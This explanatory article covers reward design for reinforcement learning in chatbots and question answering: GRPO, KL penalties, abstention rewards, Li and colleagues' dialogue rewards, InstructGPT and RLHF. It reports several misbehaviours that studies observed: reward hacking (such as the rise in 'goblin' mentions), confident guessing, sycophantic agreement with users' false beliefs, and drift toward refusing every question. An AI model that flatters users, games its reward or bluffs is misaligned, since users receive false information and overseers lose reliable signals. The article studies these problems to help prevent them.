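# Reward design in reinforcement learning for dialogue and question answering, including rewards for declining to answer

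## How a reward shapes what a chatbot says

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring its actions with a number called a reward and adjusting the program so that actions with high rewards become more frequent. Its best-known early successes came in games such as Go, where the rules determine who wins. Conversation has no such rules, so someone has to decide how much to reward a good reply, how much to penalize a wrong one, and whether to reward "I don't know". Those decisions shape how the system replies. Developers of chatbots and question-answering systems use reinforcement learning late in training, once a model can already write fluent text.

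In *Survey on reinforcement learning for language processing*, Uc-Cetina, Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues (2022) define a policy as a mapping from situations to the actions a system takes in them, and a reward as a single real number that rates a situation or an action. They write that the designer of a program that parses sentences must craft the reward but can take everything else from the grammar.

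For a chatbot, the situation is the prompt and the policy is the language model. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole response y to prompt x, written π(y | x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Many training programs therefore treat the entire response as a single action, as Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, and score it once, at the end.

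### From a score to a changed model

The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, which the formula below calls θ. Training adjusts them by a rule known as the policy gradient:

change in θ ∝ A × ∇ log π(y | x)

The second factor is the direction to shift the parameters so that response y becomes more probable. The first factor, A, is the advantage, which is how much higher y scored than a baseline. A positive advantage moves the parameters in that direction, a negative one moves them the opposite way, and an advantage larger in magnitude moves them further. Without a baseline, two responses with rewards of 7 and 9 would both become more likely, but a baseline of 8 makes the first less likely and the second more likely. Subtracting the baseline makes the updates much less noisy without changing their average.

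Reinforcement learning scores the model's own responses without showing it better ones. Training can therefore make a response more likely only if the model already produces it occasionally. If the model never writes "I don't know", training can't reward it for abstaining.

Several of the best-known methods differ mainly in where they get the baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, takes it from the model's other attempts at the same prompt. The model writes a group of responses, and response i gets the advantage

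Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model answers a question eight times, twice correctly (reward 1) and six times wrongly (reward 0). The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, which gives +1.73 for a correct response and −0.58 for a wrong one. If only one response in eight were correct, its advantage would be +2.65; if four were correct, each would have an advantage of +1. Dividing by the standard deviation thus magnifies a rare success on a hard question and a rare failure on an easy one, and some researchers omit this step for that reason. According to Lambert's textbook, omitting it weakens the learning signal from hard questions where only one attempt in the group succeeded. If all eight responses score the same, every advantage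 is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update.

A model that chases the reward alone may find responses that score well for bad reasons. The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the resulting aim as

maximize the average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

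where π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage and β sets the strength of the pull. In practice, the training program compares the two models' log-probabilities for each token and charges the difference. A response that the new model finds twice as likely as the old one did costs about 0.69β. The penalty matters most when the reward comes from another trained network, whose mistakes the policy can exploit. It has become less common since: *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists GLM-4.5 and Olmo among recent models whose developers left it out, and Lambert's textbook reports that many projects which score answers with an automatic check switch it off entirely.

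The update reinforces whatever distinguishes high-scoring responses from low-scoring ones, including traits nobody meant to reward. For example, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the habit to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, that reward tended to score responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" above responses to the same problem without them. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Training applied the reward only under the Nerdy instructions, but mentions grew by nearly the same proportion in samples without them. OpenAI attributes this partly to later training stages that reused the model's own outputs as examples. The company removed the reward signal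 and filtered the creature words out of its training data.

### Where rewards come from

The simplest reward is a hand-written formula that checks features of the text, such as its length, how much it repeats itself, or whether it follows a required layout. The formula takes little compute and anyone can inspect it, but it measures only what its designer thought to include.

Human comparisons capture more. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. In the standard version, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer response i to response j is

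P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ))

A response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every response doesn't change these probabilities. Training a chatbot against such a reward model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The score predicts which response people will choose, and they may choose a pleasant answer over a true one.

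A company can also reward a chatbot based on users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up or a decision to keep chatting. These signals are plentiful and come from real conversations, but they mostly record how the user felt at that moment.

A program can check a response by comparing it with a known answer or by running the code that the model wrote. Training with rewards from such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that an automatic check makes a response simpler to judge, but developers must still decide what to reward and by how much, since they may also want to reward style, consistency or brevity. For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly use rubric judges. A rubric lists explicit criteria for quality, a language model scores the response on each, and a formula combines the scores into one number. This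 method can be used well beyond mathematics and code, but it depends heavily on the judge.

### Counting correct answers, errors and abstentions

A system that may decline to answer can get a question right, get it wrong or abstain. A single percentage cannot show how often each happens, so researchers use several.

In this example, a model faces 100 questions and would get 80% right on the 50 easiest, 50% on the next 20, and 20% on the 30 hardest. The table shows the results under three policies.

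| | Answers everything | Skips the 30 hardest | Answers only the 50 easiest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 56 | 50 | 40 |
| Wrong | 44 | 20 | 10 |
| Abstained | 0 | 30 | 50 |
| Answer rate (answered ÷ all) | 100% | 70% | 50% |
| Precision (correct ÷ answered) | 56% | 71% | 80% |
| Error rate (wrong ÷ all) | 44% | 20% | 10% |
| Hallucination rate (wrong ÷ not correct) | 100% | 40% | 17% |
| Net score (correct − wrong) | +12 | +30 | +30 |

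The first policy ranks highest by number of correct answers, and the last ranks highest by precision. A model that answered one easy question and skipped the other 99 would rank even higher by precision, so precision needs to be read together with answer rate.

Papers define "hallucination rate" differently, so their figures may not be comparable. The table uses the definition from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 factual questions from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. It counts wrong answers as a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts them as a share of all questions, which is the error rate above. One of the two measures in *KGHaluBench* (2026) excludes abstentions from the denominator. For the middle policy, the three definitions give 40%, 20% and 29%, respectively.

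The difference matters with real models too. When AA-Omniscience appeared in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 (at its high reasoning setting) shared the best accuracy, 39% of all questions, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus answered only 36% correctly and still had the highest net score, 4.8, because it gave fewer wrong answers. That score was so low that a program which declined every question, and so scored exactly zero, would have come fourth among the 36 models. (The benchmark also has a category for partly correct answers, which count neither for nor against the net score.)

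Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain it with the example of a weather forecaster, where it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain. The model in the table would be well calibrated if it attached "80% sure" to its answers on the easiest questions and "50% sure" to those on the next 20. If it attached "95% sure" to all 70, it would be badly overconfident, even though its precision, error rate and net score would be the same as before.

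### The break-even confidence

Whether a model should answer depends on its chance of being right and on the three rewards. Call that chance q, and let the rewards be r_c for a correct answer, r_w for a wrong one and r_a for an abstention. Answering earns q × r_c + (1 − q) × r_w on average. Abstaining earns r_a for certain. Answering pays more when

q > (r_a − r_w) / (r_c − r_w)

The right-hand side is the break-even confidence. C. K. Chow published the rule in 1970 for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories and may reject an input they cannot place. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) gives Chow's version in terms of costs, and replacing each cost with a negative reward converts it to the form used here. If a wrong label costs 1, a right label 0 and a rejection 0.2, the classifier should assign a label only when its confidence is above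 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses this example to show that confidences of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. A system can therefore learn when to abstain without learning to state an accurate probability.

In most work on language models, a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ points. The break-even confidence is then λ / (1 + λ). The next table shows the total reward of each policy on the same 100 questions for four values of λ.

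| Error penalty λ | Break-even confidence | Answers everything | Skips the 30 hardest | Answers only the 50 easiest | Answers nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 56 | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 12 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −76 | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | −340 | −130 | −50 | 0 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, even guesses with a 20% chance of being right are worth making. At λ = 1, two policies tie because they differ only on questions where answering and declining have the same expected reward. At λ = 3, only the easiest questions are worth answering. At λ = 9, even those are not, because an 80% chance of gaining one point does not make up for a 20% chance of losing nine.

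The top row is ordinary right-or-wrong grading, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else. The formula gives (0 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 0, so guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining at any confidence above zero. Kalai and colleagues blame this incentive for much of what language models make up. The same problem appears in GRPO, where Wei and colleagues consider a group of two responses, an abstention and a wrong answer. If both earn −1, their advantages are zero and training favors neither. If the abstention earns 0 instead, its reward is one standard deviation above the group mean and the wrong answer's is one below.

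A designer can also choose the confidence t above which the model should answer, then set the penalty for a wrong answer to λ = t / (1 − t). Kalai and colleagues propose stating both numbers in a test's instructions, much as India's JEE and some other national exams tell candidates that errors lose marks. Their paper lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3. Alternatively, the designer can fix the penalty and vary the reward for abstaining. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, an abstention reward of 0.3 makes answering worthwhile only above 30% confidence. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varies the abstention reward in this way and reports that moderate values reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

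In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested λ in practice by training separate copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on competition mathematics with different penalties. Raising λ from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% of the total and raised precision from 88.6% to 95.8%, but abstentions rose from almost none to 34%. The intermediate setting, λ = 1, looks better for most uses because it nearly halved the errors, to 6.25%, and the model still solved 87.6% of the problems. Precision at λ = 10 was above the break-even confidence of 91%, as expected, because 91% is the minimum for answering each question and the model's confidence in many answers is well above it.

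However, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can cancel the effect of the penalty. In the earlier group of two correct and six wrong responses, suppose a wrong answer scores −9 instead of 0. The mean drops to −6.5 and the standard deviation grows to 4.33, but the advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58. λ can affect the advantages only in a group that contains correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found that such groups were rare and became rarer as training went on. They offer this as the reason an earlier attempt to train one model for many confidence targets produced a model that ignored the target. After they removed the division and rescaled the penalties to keep training stable, raising the target in the prompt from 10% to 90% increased the abstention rate from about 19%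 to 49% and precision from about 68% to 81%.

Break-even confidence describes the best policy for a given reward, but training may not reach that policy. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that under some conditions a model drifts towards refusing every question.

### Two reasons to abstain

A model may be right to answer "I don't know" for two different reasons. The question may leave out information that anyone would need to answer it, as in "Maria gave away three apples. How many does she have left?", which omits how many she had. Or the question may have an answer that the model may not have learned, such as the birth date of an obscure nineteenth-century surveyor. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) separates these as the answerability of the question and the confidence of the model. It adds a third ground for declining,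 conflict with human values, which covers refusals of harmful requests and is separate from uncertainty.

Evaluations do not always distinguish questions with no known answer from questions the model itself cannot answer. The grading instructions of *AbstentionBench* (2025) use a single category to accept responses that recognize the answer is unknown or outside the model's knowledge. Those in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) use separate labels, "unanswerable" for a response that blames insufficient information and "abstain" for any other way of declining. The reasons models fail to decline also differ between the two cases. For unanswerable problems, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that models trained to reason at length often detect internally that a problem has no solution but do not say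 so.

The distinction also changes what a designer can reward. For the question about Maria, "cannot be determined" is the correct answer, so the designer can label it as correct in the dataset and give it the full point. The question about the surveyor's birthday can't have a fixed label, because the right response depends on what the model knows and may change during training. Giving "I don't know" a full point there would be a mistake, because when r_a equals r_c, the break-even confidence is 100% and a model could get the maximum reward without answering anything.

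## Hand-written rewards for conversation: the dialogue generator of Li and colleagues

Early dialogue systems each did one narrow job, so their designers could reward finishing it without defining a good reply. NJFun, a telephone system that AT&T researchers tested around 2000, looked up things to do in New Jersey. It earned +1 at the end of a call if it had searched the database for exactly the activity, place and time of day in the caller's assigned task, and −1 otherwise. The researchers let it learn only whether to ask open or narrow questions and whether to confirm the speech recognizer's output with the caller. Even so, two options in each of 42 situations made about 4.4 trillion policies possible.

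In *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Singh, Litman and colleagues had NJFun make its choices at random during 311 calls, then computed the best policy from those calls. That policy began with an open question, asked narrower ones when it had to ask again, and mostly asked for confirmation when the recognizer's confidence was low. Task completion rose from 52% in the random calls to 64% in 124 test calls, just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.059). Callers' ratings of the system did not change significantly.

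Many later systems also paid a price for each turn. Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, trained a restaurant information line with

reward = 20 × (1 if the call succeeded, 0 if not) − number of turns

*Is the User Enjoying the Conversation?* (2021) calls this the most common reward for task dialogue. The sizes of the turn penalty and the success reward determine how cautious the system becomes. An extra confirmation question loses one point, so it raises the expected reward only if it increases the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points. Success can also be ambiguous. Su and colleagues give the example of a caller whose task was to get a restaurant's phone number and address. The caller never asked for the address and rated the call a success, but the automatic check counted it as a failure.

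### Three terms for a good turn

Casual conversation has no task to complete. In 2016, researchers typically built chatbots for it by training a network to predict the next line of a dialogue. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2016) described two faults in such models. The models answered "I don't know" to almost anything, because the phrase is common in the training data and fits most contexts. And when two copies talked to each other, they got stuck, for example repeating "See you later" forever. Training a model to predict only the next line ignores how that line affects the rest of the conversation, so Li and colleagues had two copies of a model talk to each other and rewarded each turn, a, for three properties.

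Ease of answering comes first. The researchers listed eight dull replies, such as "I have no idea", and measured how likely each was to follow the turn:

r₁ = −(1/8) × Σ [log p(s | a) / N_s]

A turn scores well if dull replies to it are unlikely. The sum runs over the dull replies s, and N_s is the number of tokens in s. The probability p comes from the original next-line model, which stays fixed, so the policy can't raise its reward by changing the estimate.

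The term for new information compares a speaker's turn with the same speaker's previous one:

r₂ = −log cos(h_previous, h_current)

Here each h is the list of numbers with which the network represents a turn, and the cosine is near 1 when two turns mean nearly the same thing. A cosine of 0.9 earns about 0.1, and a cosine of 0.5 earns about 0.7. (The formula has no value for a cosine of zero or below.)

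A model could satisfy both terms with surprising nonsense, so the last term rewards coherence:

r₃ = log p(a | previous two turns) / N_a + log p_back(q | a) / N_q

The first half of this reward measures how well the reply follows from the conversation. The second half uses a model trained in reverse to predict the partner's last turn, q, from the reply. A stock reply gives few clues about what came before it, so it scores poorly on the second half even if it scores well on the first.

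The total reward is

r = 0.25 r₁ + 0.25 r₂ + 0.5 r₃

These weights determine how much of one property makes up for a loss in another. A turn that makes the dull replies four times less likely per token than another turn does gains 0.35 points, which exactly offsets the turn itself being half as likely per token, given the conversation so far. Li and colleagues chose the weights by hand and tested only the full mixture, so their results do not show how much each term contributed.

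### Training in three stages

Li and colleagues first trained the model to predict lines, using about 80 million pairs from OpenSubtitles, a collection of film and television subtitles. Its replies were often too dull to give reinforcement learning much variety, so they added a stage that used the coherence term alone as the reward. In this stage, they trained the opening tokens of each reply by ordinary prediction and the rest by reinforcement, gradually shifting all the tokens to reinforcement.

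The two copies then talked to each other, starting each conversation from a message in the subtitles and replying in turn. The simulated conversations were two turns long at first and grew to at most five. The researchers stopped at five because, with five candidate replies at every step, five turns allow 3,125 different conversations. The update for each turn used the summed reward of the conversation, so a question could be rewarded for the answer it drew.

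### Longer conversations, but not clearly better replies

On 1,000 test messages, simulated conversations lasted an average of 2.68 turns with the original model, 3.40 after the coherence stage and 4.48 after the full training. However, the researchers counted a conversation as over when a speaker used a dull phrase from a list of eight or repeated more than 80% of the words in their previous turn. The first two reward terms discourage almost the same two behaviors, so some of the gain comes from training the model on nearly what the test measured.

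The wording also became more varied, as the number of distinct words per 1,000 tokens rose from 6.2 in the original model to 11 after the coherence stage and 17 at the end.

Human judges provide better evidence. They compared the final model with the one from the coherence stage, three judges to each item.

| What the judges compared | Final model better | Earlier model better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
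| Quality of a single reply (500 items) | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Which reply is easier to answer (500 items) | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Quality of a five-turn conversation (200 items) | 72% | 12% | 16% |

The quality of single replies did not clearly improve, which Li and colleagues expected because they had trained the model for the whole conversation. The 72% is a large margin, but the judges read conversations between two copies of the model, so the experiment does not show how well the model would converse with a person.

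The sample replies suggest how the model increased its reward. When asked its age, the earlier model replied "I'm 16", and the final one added "why are you asking?" Li and colleagues noticed that the final model tended to end its turn with a question, which prompted the other speaker to continue. It also sometimes went off topic. Because r₂ compares only a speaker's consecutive turns, the model could still get stuck in longer loops, with two speakers repeatedly asking each other's name and age.

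### "I don't know" as a fault in conversation

The list of dull replies included "I don't know what you are talking about", and the design countered such replies in several ways. The first reward term penalized a speaker for messages likely to prompt them. The backward half of the coherence term discouraged the speaker from using them itself, since they fit almost any question. The length measure counted a conversation as over when one appeared. The researchers also filtered the opening messages, keeping the 800,000 out of 10 million that were least likely to receive the reply quoted above.

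This was reasonable for imitation film dialogue. The model had no name or age to be unsure of, so "I have no idea" was just a poor line in answer to "What's your full name?" But the reward depended on how probable the words were, and it could not distinguish an evasive "I don't know" from an honest one or a true lively reply from a false one. When asked whether it played football, the earlier model answered no and the final model answered that it loved football. In factual question answering, this reward would discourage a system from abstaining, however low its chance of being right.

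### What each term does alone

Cai, Wan and colleagues (2022), in *Learning as Conversation*, ran the comparison that Li and colleagues had left out, with a different pair of terms. They trained a "teacher" model to convey the contents of a short passage by chatting with a "student" model that could not see it. The coverage reward was the increase in word overlap between the passage and the conversation that each teacher turn brought about. The coherence reward came from a network trained to tell the real next reply in a conversation from replies that came later. The combined reward was

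R = 0.7 × coverage + 0.3 × coherence

The researchers also kept training the model to predict human conversations, because the rewards alone would have led to ungrammatical text. The table gives their results on news articles. Human evaluators chatted with each teacher, then tried to fill in blanks in sentences from the passage and rated the conversation.

| Reward | Word overlap with passage | Coherence, by network (0–1) | Blanks filled | Coherence, by people (1–3) | Overall quality, by people (0–3) |
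|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9 | 0.52 | 28.1% | 2.28 | 1.87 |
| Coverage only | 81.5 | 0.25 | 58.6% | 2.14 | 2.37 |
| Coherence only | 30.5 | 0.85 | 40.2% | 2.40 | 1.93 |
| Both | 65.8 | 0.60 | 52.5% | 2.57 | 2.53 |

When trained on the coverage reward alone, the teacher copied long stretches of the passage and ignored the question. Its turns averaged 36 words, up from 16. When asked what the Concorde airliner was famous for, it gave the years in which the plane first flew and entered service. The teacher trained on coherence alone addressed the question but garbled the fact, answering that Concorde was famous for "the speed of sound at Mach 2.04". The teacher trained on both rewards gave the correct answer, that the plane flew at more than twice the speed of sound.

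The automatic measures showed the same pattern on Wikipedia passages and research abstracts, where rewarding either quality alone lowered the score for the other. The human results were less consistent. Rewarding only coverage lowered people's coherence ratings on Wikipedia and news but not on abstracts, and rewarding only coherence helped people fill in more blanks on Wikipedia and news. Agreement between evaluators was weak, with an average correlation of 0.16, perhaps because each asked their own questions. The mixture of rewards had the highest overall rating on all three kinds of text, though its lead on Wikipedia was only 0.03 points.

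### Choosing the weights

How much a term can add to the reward depends on its scale as well as its weight. Cai and colleagues gave coverage a weight of 0.7 and coherence a weight of 0.3, but they capped the coverage score at 0.5, while coherence could reach 1. A turn could therefore earn at most 0.35 points for coverage and 0.30 for coherence.

Designers can also estimate the weights from data. Walker (2011), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, argued that task completion, user satisfaction and user effort each miss something important when used alone. Walker's system, ELVIS, read people their email over the phone. After 219 calls, a regression on the callers' satisfaction surveys produced this reward:

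0.27 × task completed + 0.54 × speech recognition score − 0.09 × rate of interruptions + 0.15 × rate of rejections

A rejection was a turn in which ELVIS told the caller that it had not understood. Rejections had a positive weight in the formula, but this is hard to interpret because the recognition score also takes them into account. The formula explained 39% of the variation in satisfaction, so the reward left out most of what callers liked or disliked.

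Adding terms to a reward does not necessarily improve results. *Jointly Reinforced User Simulator and Task-oriented Dialog System with Simplified Generative Architecture* (2022) compared two rewards for a task-oriented dialogue system. The first was 1 for success and 0 for failure. The second was a sum that added 0.1 for each request, subtracted 0.5 for each repetition and included the share of tasks completed. Both improved on supervised training, but the success-only reward worked best, even after the researchers rescaled the sum to run from 0 to 1.

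### From formulas to learned rewards

Li and colleagues concluded that a hand-written reward could not capture everything that matters in a conversation, and that the ideal reward would come from people. Because human ratings were expensive, Li's Stanford dissertation, *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), instead used a second network trained to distinguish human replies from machine ones. The chatbot's reward for a reply was the probability that this network assigned to the reply being human. This removed the need to list the properties of a good turn, although a reply can sound human and still be false. Other researchers kept rewarding particular qualities, such as positive sentiment, and *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog* (2019) added low toxicity.

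Su and colleagues had already reduced the number of human judgments needed to train their restaurant system. A statistical model estimated whether each call had succeeded, and the system asked the caller only when the estimate was uncertain. The callers' answers improved the estimates, which supplied the reward for training the policy. Reward models trained on human comparisons later extended this idea to open-ended replies, and some newer methods score a reply by how the rest of the conversation turns out.

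## Rewards from human approval: InstructGPT and the GPT-4o rollback

With a reward model, the designer no longer has to define a good reply, but the chatbot learns from everything that influences people's choices, including a reply's length, its tone and whether it agrees with the reader.

### From comparisons to a reward

Developers train the reward model by adjusting its scores until the probabilities from the Bradley–Terry formula fit the choices people made. If a labeler chose response w over response l, the loss, which training tries to reduce, is

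loss = −log P(w preferred to l) = log(1 + e^−(r_w − r_l))

Suppose a user asks, "Why did Einstein fail math at school?" Response A offers plausible reasons, and response B explains that Einstein was actually good at math. If the reward model initially scores both at 0, each has a 50% chance of being preferred and the loss is 0.69. If a labeler chooses B, training raises B's score and lowers A's. The loss falls to 0.31 when B leads by one point and to 0.13 when it leads by two.

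Labelers often disagree, however. If 60% choose A, the average loss is lowest when A leads by log(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41 points, even if those labelers chose A because they believe the myth too.

Next, developers train the chatbot to maximize this reward minus β times its KL divergence from the original model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze the policy that would do this perfectly:

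π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y) / β)

If the original model wrote only A and B, each half the time, the trained model's ratio of A to B would be e^(0.41/β). At β = 1, A would make up 60% of the responses, the same as its share of the labelers' votes. At β = 0.5 its share would be 69%, and at β = 0.1 it would be 98%. A modest majority among labelers can therefore lead to nearly uniform behavior in the chatbot when the KL penalty is weak. Real training only approximates this result.

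### InstructGPT

OpenAI's InstructGPT made the method widely known. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues started from GPT-3, which often continued the text of a request instead of fulfilling it. When they asked it in French for a story about a time-traveling frog, it wrote three more story assignments.

The team hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good responses. GPT-3 learned to imitate these through supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. This was efficient because ranking nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned from the comparisons, and the team used it to train chatbots of up to 175 billion parameters on 31,000 further prompts. They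 trained the chatbots with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that takes its baseline from a second network instead of from a group of responses.

Training on the reward alone made the model worse at some standard tests of reading and translation. Strengthening the KL penalty did not fully fix this and lowered the reward considerably. Mixing in some of GPT-3's original training, predicting internet text, worked better.

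Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of the task. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Labelers also chose InstructGPT over the model trained only on the contractors' examples 73% of the time, which is the best evidence that the reward model contributed to the improvement.

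The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. The reward model came close to this rate, predicting 72% of choices by labelers whose comparisons it was trained on and 70% of choices by other labelers.

InstructGPT also made up fewer facts than GPT-3. On tasks such as summarization, where a response should contain only information from the supplied text, it added unsupported information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When a prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" if they were unsure, InstructGPT was more likely than GPT-3 to give an uninformative answer rather than a false one. These comparisons do not show how much of the improvement came from the reward and how much from imitating the contractors.

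During training, the team asked labelers to put helpfulness first, because it had postponed deciding how to weigh helpfulness against possible harm. In the final evaluations, it asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The reward model had therefore learned from judgments made under a different standard from the one the team ultimately cared about.

### Length and style

Labelers may prefer a longer response even when the extra text adds nothing useful. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta tried to keep such preferences out of its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta filtered out comparisons between responses that differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model would not rely on either. It also tracked which stylistic features were more common in winning responses than in losing ones, and penalized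 very long responses during reinforcement learning. Average response length stayed between about 50 and 65 tokens through 15 versions of the model.

An experiment with emojis suggests that correcting the reward model may not be enough. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so an emoji could not directly raise the reward. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute the increase to the chatbot copying the style of earlier turns in the training conversations, and they began cleaning those turns as well. Emojis could also have increased along with another trait that the reward model favored, such as enthusiasm, even with emojis removed from its input.

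### Confident wording

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared how often models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families used phrases that express certainty or doubt. The base models, trained only to predict text, favored expressions of doubt, while the models trained with RLHF favored certainty.

A model's probabilities can also become overconfident, whatever words it uses. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of open models, from base models to finished chatbots. They measured the gap between the log probabilities of each model's top two answers. Later training made this gap 2 to 20 times as large, depending on the model and the test. Accuracy changed by only a few percentage points on three of the four tests and by up to 17 on the fourth. The finished chatbots typically gave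 their top answer a probability between 89% and nearly 100%, well above their accuracy. Some of the increase appeared during supervised fine-tuning, before any training on comparisons between responses, so a bias in those comparisons cannot explain all of it.

InstructGPT had the opposite fault of hedging too much. Asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed several factors and outcomes. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that they partly caused this habit by telling labelers to reward humility about uncertain facts. Such instructions can counter a preference for confidence, but they may also teach a chatbot to hedge when the answer is clear. To avoid this, labelers would need to know which answers deserved doubt, and a comparison records only which answer they preferred, not whether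 its hedging was justified.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the cost of truth or good advice. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) tested whether the reward model for Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot, encouraged sycophancy. The researchers had a chatbot write several responses to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Some kinds of sycophancy became more common as they chose from more responses. The Claude 2 reward model also consistently selected more sycophantic responses than a version designed to avoid sycophancy. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written response that agreed with the user's mistake to a correct one.

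Later measurements suggest that people's preference for agreement is weak overall. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human choices: paid workers' choices of the more helpful response (HH-RLHF), votes by the public (Chatbot Arena), and choices by people in five countries (Community Alignment). A language model graded how strongly each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable response minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one.

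| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the more agreeable response | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Chose the less agreeable response | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims (points) | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

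Many of the larger gaps occurred where agreement was appropriate, but Chatbot Arena voters favored agreement most strongly when the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships. Who the raters are and what they are asked therefore matter as much as any general human taste for flattery.

Even a weak preference can matter after optimization. Excluding ties, people in HH-RLHF chose the more agreeable response 59% of the time, close to the 60% in the Einstein example. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a model could learn a general link between agreement and reward from cases where the user was right, then apply it where the user is wrong. They examined people's choices but did not train models on them, so they did not test how often this happens.

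Shapira and colleagues prove when optimization increases agreement with false beliefs. A brief training run increases it if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones. As the KL penalty weakens, the result depends instead on the average of e^(r/β), so a few agreeing responses with very high scores can outweigh many good corrections. The size of the increase also depends on how often the original model agrees. At β = 1, the 0.41-point lead in the Einstein example raises the share of agreeing responses from 50% to 60%, but would raise a share of 1% to only 1.5%.

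Human preferences are not the only source of sycophancy. Yao and colleagues found that base models already shifted towards an answer that the prompt attributed to a user or a professor. When the researchers replied to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," the base models mostly kept their answers. Finished chatbots usually abandoned more than half of the answers they held least firmly and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. Models already gave in like this after supervised fine-tuning. Preference optimization, a later stage that trains a model on comparisons between responses, then reduced the behavior in the Tülu 3 family of models and increased it in the OLMo 2 family.

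### Attempts to correct the reward

Shapira and colleagues propose lowering the reward for responses that agree with a false belief, by just enough to keep such responses from becoming more common than in the original model. In the Einstein example, this would subtract 0.41 points from response A and leave the two responses equally common. The method requires a way to recognize false beliefs, because penalizing every agreement would also discourage the model from confirming true ones.

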